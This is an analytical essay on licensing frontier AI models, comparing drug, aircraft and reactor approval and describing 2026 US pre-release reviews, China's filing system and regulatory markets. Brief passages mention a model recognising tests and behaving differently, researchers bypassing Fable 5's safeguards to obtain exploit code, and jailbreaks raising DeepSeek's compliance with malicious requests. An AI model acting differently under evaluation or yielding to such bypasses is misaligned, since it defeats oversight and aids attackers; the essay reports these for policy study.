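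Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. Its main attraction is that a regulator probably demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so the company runs tests that it would otherwise skip.

They nevertheless expect that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, first because the product is harder to define. A pill has a fixed formula, whereas customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Researchers can name the outcomes they will count before a drug trial starts, such as heart attacks, but nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong with a frontier model or knows how likely each harm is.

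Harm from a dangerous AI model may also spread from one place to another and affect people who never used it, and a regulator cannot recall copies of the model. A bad drug, by contrast, mostly harms the people who take it, and the harm dwindles once they stop. Finally, responsibility is divided among those who train the model, host it, adapt it and build products on it, so a licence held by the original developer doesn't cover everyone who affects safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which also draws on the FDA, addresses this with separate recommendations for each layer of the supply chain.

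Carpenter and Ezell also worry that an agency may face more firms than it can manage. Salvador answers that few developers can afford to train frontier models. But he also cites a projection that matching a model that cost over $150 million to train in 2024 would cost only $1 million by 2028. If that happened and the agency had to cover every model of that ability, it would have many more firms to oversee.

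The requirement that a drug must work is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether systems do what their makers promise. A product's benefit affects how much risk a regulator will accept, so the FDA allows side effects in a cancer drug that it would never allow in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a regulator has no single benefit to weigh against the risk.

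Carpenter and Ezell identify problems with approval but don't reject it altogether. They suggest that governments learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could overcome some of these problems.

### Aircraft

The FAA licenses an aircraft in several steps. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. For the type certificate, the FAA and the manufacturer agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then tests components under load on the ground, exposes the aircraft to extreme conditions and flies prototypes. It pays for these tests, but the FAA charges American manufacturers no fee for its own certification work.

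Salvador would adapt this process to AI. A developer planning a large training run would first need permission, and would have to describe the model, its expected abilities and its security. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions for lawful use. Salvador acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them, which took decades in aviation.

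American airlines have an excellent record. Salvador counts two deaths between 2010 and his 2024 report, with more than ten million flights a year. His count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, and it predates the January 2025 collision with an army helicopter near Washington that killed 67 people. Much of the airlines' safety record is due to pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation.

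The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's staff. Since 2009 Boeing has run a unit of employees who act for the FAA but are paid by Boeing. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in the unit, and an FAA office of a few dozen supervised them.

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing type certificate. The review for an amendment concentrates on what has changed since the earlier design. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, a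 false reading set it off repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

The FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing, eventually including the one that covered the MCAS software. Boeing first described MCAS as a weak system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. They also did not learn that in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not report it.

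The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But its central charge has held up. Boeing admitted in a 2021 criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

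The agency also misjudged the risk it did know about. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can alter the flight path without the pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new and critical design feature, it must review the assumptions behind the feature, including those about how pilots will react. It must also individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. The act also protects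 whistleblowers at manufacturers.

Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not have replaced so many engineers. In 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against its delegated staff, because managers could still influence the staff's pay. Outside auditors paid by the company they audit have a similar conflict of interest, though they at least have other clients.

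Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as a modest change, because airlines did not want to pay for new simulator training. AI developers would have a similar reason to describe a new model as a minor update under ControlAI's proposal to approve automatically any model that closely resembles a licensed one. The proposal would save a great deal of work, but the regulator would need to run some tests of its own before accepting a developer's description.

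### Reactors

An American reactor traditionally needs a construction permit before work starts and an operating licence before the owner loads fuel. The evidence consists mostly of calculation, because nobody can melt down full-sized reactors to find out how often it happens. Engineers list the sequences of events that could damage the core and multiply the probabilities along each one. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, the yearly probability of losing all power is

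0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or once in 50,000 years.

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If one flood can disable both, the true probability could be hundreds of times higher. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami cut off nearly all the plant's backup power, and three cores melted.

The proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from nuclear practice. Developers would submit a safety case before starting a training run, and regulators might eventually have to approve some runs in advance. Reactors must also have features that prevent accidents, and Mark and Scher suggest that frontier developers should similarly have to isolate their systems and guard against model theft. These measures seem easier to inspect than a model's behaviour.

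The NRC charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour of staff time, although a 2024 law lowered the rate for advanced reactors. A slow review therefore raises the applicant's fees as well as delaying the project, whereas the FDA's flat fee stays the same. The two-step licence created a larger risk, that a company would build a plant it could never run commercially. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, because the state and county refused to take part in an evacuation plan and its owner gave it up in 1989. That year the NRC introduced a combined licence that settles most questions before construction.

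Radiation from American commercial reactors has caused no confirmed deaths among the public. Liability insurance and the industry's own peer inspections probably contributed to this record. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, mainly because utilities had stopped applying. Critics of licensing often cite nuclear power as a safe industry that regulation made too expensive to expand.

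*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, argues that regulation drove the rise in reactor construction costs. It revisits a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which compared seven countries and found that these costs climbed steeply in the United States while falling in South Korea. Heikkilä's Finnish thesis on reactor costs, *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin*, provides more specific evidence. Two features added to the Korean APR1000 design to meet European rules, a structure to catch molten fuel and a second containment shell, accounted for a significant part of one cost difference that Heikkilä examined.

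On the other side, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) analyzes five decades of American construction costs. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, the reverse of what manufacturers normally expect. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from items outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, and safety rules explained only part of the higher cost of containment buildings.

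An earlier MIT study, which McMahon describes in *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the West*, also attributed the West's higher costs mainly to design and construction management. It found that plants cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and more than $8,000 in the West. Heikkilä's comparison of the same French reactor design in England and China supports this view, since prices for labour and materials explained most of the cost gap.

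The two sides are partly counting the same costs under different names. When a regulator changes a rule halfway through construction, the company pays for extra concrete, idle workers, more supervisors and more interest. A year's delay on a plant financed with $5 billion of debt at 8% costs $400 million in interest alone. An accountant would record much of this as management or financing costs, even if regulation had caused it.

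Still, licensing cannot be the whole explanation. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but built them cheaply by repeating similar designs with experienced crews. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received combined licences in 2012 but were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of incomplete designs and construction problems. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates had also led utilities to cancel many orders in the 1970s and 1980s. The evidence best fits the view that safety rules raised costs substantially, most of all when they changed during construction, but that poor management and weak demand would have stopped many projects anyway.

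For AI, unstable rules look like a greater danger than strict ones. A developer can plan for a demanding test that it knows about before training. If the regulator adds the test after the developer has spent $1 billion on a model, the developer loses sales while it complies, and investors will expect it to happen again.

### How far frontier AI meets the conditions for licensing

Licensing has worked best for a defined product that a skilled regulator can test repeatedly for harms it knows how to measure. Frontier AI is partly a defined product, because a developer can freeze a model's weights and prove that the version on sale is the one the regulator tested. But the licence would also have to cover the tools and safeguards around the model.

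An evaluator can easily put the same question to a frozen model thousands of times, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a clinical trial. It is harder to know whether the results will hold in real use, because users try things that evaluators didn't think of. Unlike a drug or an aircraft wing, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

Regulators can measure everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk of a catastrophe. Ten releases without a disaster would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 26% per release, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. Reactor engineers also have few accidents to study, but they can estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of parts. Nobody can yet divide a model's behaviour into parts with known failure rates, so the condition that regulators can measure risk is largely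 unmet for the harms that most concern supporters of licensing.

The United States does not yet have a regulator with enough staff to license frontier models, but this is the easiest gap to close because there would be few applications at any one time. Salvador suggests hiring academics for particular reviews and using automated tests. The agency would still need enough experts of its own to question a developer's account of its model, as the FAA failed to question Boeing's account of MCAS.

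These precedents therefore support a licence limited to specific dangerous abilities much better than one that certifies a model as safe in general. Carpenter and Ezell sensibly advise learning from other regulation first, but the older agencies learned much from disasters. Congress strengthened drug law after the deaths of 1937 and the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and it restricted the FAA's power to delegate after two crashes. Mark and Scher warn that society may not be able to recover from a failure of AI that surpasses human intelligence, so an AI regulator would have to learn from near misses instead. That requires a legal duty to report them.

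## Model licensing in practice in the United States and China

In June 2026, officials began deciding when American frontier models could go on sale. Unlike the FDA, the FAA and the NRC, they had no licensing statute, an arrangement known as de facto licensing. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023, under published rules. Neither system closely resembles the licences that American reformers propose, but both show what happens when officials control releases.

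### A voluntary review with a narrow disclaimer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together. The public might wait considerably longer than 30 days, since the release to partners could come first.

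The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law without breaching the order, and it did so ten days later. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

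### How an export rule stopped a model at home

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

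Late in the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he ordered the company to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Export officials call this an "is-informed" letter because it informs one company that it needs a licence for a transaction that other companies may carry out without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, and they often come before a public rule.

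The letter halted sales inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. Lutnick treated use of the models over the internet as this kind of sharing, so every foreign user needed a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

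The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

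Both grounds look weak for an order this broad. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner. However, Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law is flexible and that Commerce has repeatedly treated advanced AI as within its authority. A foreign user can also get most of the value of the model's weights even if they never leave an American data centre.

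The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to give notice and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't make the usual and easier argument that the decision was unreasonable. Commerce can therefore issue an export letter much faster than an agency can withdraw an ordinary licence, and the letter is much harder to contest.

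Anthropic complied with the order without suing. One of its customers, the litigation software start-up Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Release by negotiation

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies could now use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

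The terms resembled a licence with conditions. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. This gave Commerce influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built, although the dispute had been about a single technique for bypassing one model's safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its commitments.

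OpenAI went through a gentler version of the same process. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, giving access to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

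No law required OpenAI to wait those 13 days, but the company had just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight, and the administration was open about the connection. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

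The administration finished the review framework around 1 August and went through it with leading developers at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Various officials carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment where employees have limited access and detailed logs record who uses it.

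If that last limit applies to the developer's own staff, the framework is stricter in one respect than many proposals for formal licensing, which don't cover what a company does with a model before release. Frontier developers use their newest models for their own research, so losing access to one for a month would slow work on the next.

### What the American system lacks

Writers with different politics call this arrangement licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto and involuntary system of approval before release. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress describe it in much the same way. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that nobody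 outside the administration can tell whether it was.

Developers cannot look up the standard their models have to meet, because the threshold for a covered model is classified and the framework is secret. Asked why, an official told Axios in August that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" a document to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text. On 30 October the government answered that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index of these records lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. One of the exemptions claimed for it covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile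 with the official's suggestion that the framework was unclassified.

The letter of 12 June also gave Anthropic no specific account of the security problem, and the company says it received the evidence only verbally. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case which weaknesses would get a model recalled. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

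The only time limit is the 30 days of voluntary review. The export controls applied "until further notice", so Anthropic could not know how long they would last. It had no independent official or tribunal to appeal to within the process, and had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order.

Without published criteria, it is also hard to show that officials treat companies equally. Anthropic was already in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon, and Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled it out. The quick release of GPT-5.6 after a polite request is consistent with favouritism, but also with OpenAI having cooperated earlier. Conner describes a more worrying hypothetical in which officials secretly let one political party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

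Smaller companies have a different complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that only a few developers attended the briefing. The framework excludes open models, which spares their developers a review, but some of those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also favors large developers, because one that has read the rules can design its next model around them while smaller rivals have to guess.

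### The case for a fast power, and its costs

The administration's security argument deserves more weight than its procedure. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment and "wasn't based on a phone call", referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had been unwilling to address the concerns.

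Anthropic disputes that there was much to address. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can check it by running the same tests on the other models. If the result is right, the recall kept almost nothing from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming.

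But officials did not have two weeks to study the question, and requiring them to be sure before acting would make the power useless in an emergency. Suppose a halted model is worth $50 million a day to its developer and users, and a halt would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe if the warning proved correct. An 18-day halt costs $900 million, so it is worthwhile if the warning is at least 0.9% likely to be right. A 60-day halt costs $3 billion, which raises the threshold to 3%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short halt, but officials should need stronger evidence to prolong it.

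This supports a power to act first and explain soon afterwards. Officials could halt a release for, say, two weeks, but would then have to justify the halt to a court or let it expire. They could show classified evidence to a judge in private. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent statutory process. The MONITOR Act covers approval before release, so Congress would still need separate rules for emergencies after release.

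Nobody has published a good estimate of the losses the June controls caused. Anthropic says it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, who all lost access for more than two weeks. Legion had built its platform around Fable and had employees in Canada. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allied countries also lost tools for cyber defence, so the order weakened some of the people it aimed to protect. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* made the same objection to the delay of OpenAI's own model, arguing that limited previews should not become the default because they keep the best tools from defenders.

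The effect on Anthropic's investors can only be judged from forecasts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the pessimistic case for Anthropic's value 90 days ahead at about $627 billion during the ban and $720 billion after it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one model of the company's finances, but the pattern makes sense, because investors could expect Anthropic to survive a two-week recall, while the possibility of another recall reduced the company's value in the worst cases.

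### China's filing system

China's approval system began with interim measures on generative AI, a public regulation issued by seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) that took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost every public chatbot. Companies that only use a model internally, or develop one without offering it to the Chinese public, do not have to file. An app built on a model that has already passed usually needs only a simpler registration with a provincial office.

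Chinese law calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence because a provider that launches without completing it risks an order to suspend the service. The provider tests its own model or hires an evaluator, then sends the results to the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials there review the documents and prompt the model themselves before passing the application to the national office.

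A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests, and a national standard has since incorporated most of them. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups: threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult.

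These tolerances suit offensive answers better than dangerous ones. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in the first test, or answer 15 forbidden questions in the second, and still pass, but even one answer explaining how to make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The 2024 standard urges developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them.

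Approval generally takes months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed on its first attempt for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the whole process took months. The CAC had still recorded 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025.

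The clearest evidence of the system's effects concerns speech. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and the answers they did give were shorter and less accurate. The difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between asking in Chinese and in English, which suggests that censored training data is not the whole explanation. The study cannot separate the effects of the filing rules from those of China's other censorship laws, but the filing rules do require tests for this behaviour.

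There is much less evidence of protection against dangerous misuse. The American testing centre CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. CAISI is part of a rival government, and a chatbot filed with Chinese regulators may have filters that the underlying model lacks. Still, a company could satisfy the Chinese standard on political speech while leaving its model easy to misuse.

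Hundreds of approvals suggest that China's filing requirement has not closed the market to newcomers. Months of preparation presumably hurt a start-up more than Alibaba, and the lighter procedure for apps gives small companies a reason to build on someone else's model. Foreign developers face the greatest disadvantage, although OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to serve China.

### Published censorship and secret security review

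A Chinese applicant can read the regulation, count the test questions and check the list of approved services, while an American developer outside the White House briefings can do none of these things. However, Chinese officials do not publish the questions they ask or their reasons for refusing a model, and a company has little chance of defeating the CAC in court. American courts are far more independent, but a developer that receives a private request has no formal decision to challenge.

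The American process has been much faster, taking 13 days for GPT-5.6 compared with months for a typical Chinese filing. This is partly because American officials have dealt with a few models from companies they already knew, whereas the CAC processes hundreds of services. The American review would probably slow down if it covered as many.

American officials have also chosen a better thing to test, because a model's ability to break into computers bears directly on large-scale harm, while China mainly examines what a chatbot says. The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to test political answers openly, but under a secret framework officials could ask developers to change those answers without the public finding out.

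Both systems have a large gap for open models. China's rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so a developer can publish a model's weights for the rest of the world without filing. The American framework deliberately excludes open models. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the exploit demonstration that led to Fable's recall, stayed on the market throughout the recall.

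## Regulatory markets: licensing private overseers

American and Chinese officials deal directly with the developers whose models they review. In a regulatory market, officials would instead license private regulators, non-governmental bodies that oversee the companies that hire them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, first circulated this proposal in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) applies it in detail to commercial drones. The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), extends it to frontier models. Clark now works at Anthropic, which would be a client of these regulators.

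Hadfield and Clark think existing AI rules have a technical deficit and a democratic one. The technical deficit is a lack of detail. Canadian toy rules limit how fast a flame may travel across a doll's fabric, but no law defines a "fair" or "robust" AI system in comparable detail. Governments have mostly left those details to industry standards bodies. This creates the democratic deficit, because engineers employed by the companies end up settling political questions, such as what counts as discrimination. In a regulatory market, government would make the political choices and paid private specialists would do the engineering.

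### How the market would work

The government first sets an outcome-based standard, which specifies the required result but leaves the method open. For self-driving cars, the standard might be a maximum accident rate. Where a numerical target isn't suitable, it might be a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, then apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Government licenses several in each field and requires every company in the field to hire one. The contract and authority from government let the regulator impose requirements on its client and fine it. A regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes a crash.

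Government checks the regulators' results. It could compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators, sample banks' transactions for money laundering, or try to hack drones that a regulator has approved. If a regulator fails, government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost, efficiency and method. A drone regulator might win clients by finding a cheaper way to train image-recognition software to resist deliberately misleading pictures. Regulators should not compete on how much safety they deliver, because each must achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. Clients therefore have little reason to pay for more than the government's minimum standard. Clark and Hadfield suggest rewarding better regulators with good publicity or temporary exclusive access to part of the market.

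Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier models is the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would license these companies if their work justified high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks could not get the model to help non-state groups make dangerous toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" means, and might replace that judgement with specific measurements as the science improved.

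The same regulator could work in many countries without those countries agreeing on rules. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Each country licenses only the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company hires one that is licensed in the countries where it wants to sell.

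### Lawyers and medical devices

England and Wales have had something close to a regulatory market for lawyers since the Legal Services Act of 2007. Parliament set the objectives and created a Legal Services Board, which approves and supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers. There were nine such bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote. Anyone who wants to do certain kinds of legal work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, must get a licence from one of these regulators and pay its fees.

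New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, innovated more and had more satisfied customers. But the regulators changed little. Most grew out of the old professional bodies, and each regulated people with a particular title, such as solicitor or barrister. A solicitor who preferred the barristers' regulator would have had to retrain as a barrister, so the regulators had little fear of losing members. Clark and Hadfield conclude that government has to make switching regulators easy from the start.

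Their other encouraging case is a programme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a medical device manufacturer. Government assessors watch some of the audits to check the auditors' work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when there were 14 auditing organisations. This growth shows that companies will use such a market when it spares them several separate inspections, but it is weak evidence about safety, which Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge. The auditors also check compliance with quality-management rules more than outcomes.

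### Dean Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, keeps the competing private bodies but makes hiring one voluntary. A frontier developer could choose to have a government-authorised body certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

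Clark and Hadfield would keep an unregulated company off the market, whereas Ball would leave it exposed to lawsuits. Ball's scheme covers only frontier software, while Clark and Hadfield's could cover drones, banks or hiring. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants different approaches to compete with one another and with existing law. Developers could leave if certification proved useless or too costly. A private body could also help rival developers share safety research, which antitrust law makes risky for them to do directly.

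The weakness of Ball's proposal is that developers will join only if the protection is worth more to them than it costs. A developer that expects to pay for only a small part of the harm from misuse may stay out, for the same reason that it may skip worthwhile safety work. A judgment-proof developer gains least from a shield against catastrophic liability. The proposal is therefore likely to work better for frequent, moderate harms than for the grave ones that Ball mainly wants to address. Several states have considered or adopted laws based on private verification, and there is disagreement over whether these laws should include a liability shield.

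### A game between regulators and companies

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use evolutionary game theory to study how government should pay private regulators. Their model has two populations, 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, whose members copy whoever is doing better.

In the model, a regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. High quality requires expensive staff and tools, so the regulator's net profit is r_h = −1, compared with r_l = 0 for low quality. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company with probability p_h, and a low-quality one with probability p_l = 0. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have, but government can't. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is high-quality.

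Companies race in pairs for a prize B. A safe company takes time W and pays c = 1 for precautions. An unsafe one works s times as fast but avoids disaster only with probability p. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down to a fraction φ of the safe speed. The table gives a company's average payoff when B/W = 100, s = 1.5, φ = 0.5, p_h = 0.6 and p = 0.4 (a 60% risk of disaster).

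| Company and rival | Payoff to the company | Low-quality regulator | High-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | B/(2W) − c | 49 | 49 |
| Safe, unsafe | p_h·B/(W(1 + φ)) − c | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe, safe | p(1 − p_h)·s·B/W + p_h·φ·B/(W(1 + φ)) | 60 | 44 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | p(1 − p_h²)·s·B/(2W) + p_h²·φ·B/(2W(1 + φ)) | 30 | 25 |

The low-quality column uses p_l instead of p_h. Under a low-quality regulator, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both companies would prefer the payoff of 49 they would get if both were safe. Under a high-quality regulator, a company does better by being safe.

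With a large prize and no detection, companies learn to be safe only if p < 1/(3s), but they would be better off together if all were safe whenever p < 1/s. Between these limits lies what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone. When s = 1.5, it covers disaster risks from 33% to 78%. (The paper prints both inequalities reversed and omits s from the third payoff above. Without that s, the payoffs would be 40 and 36, and companies would learn the same behaviour.)

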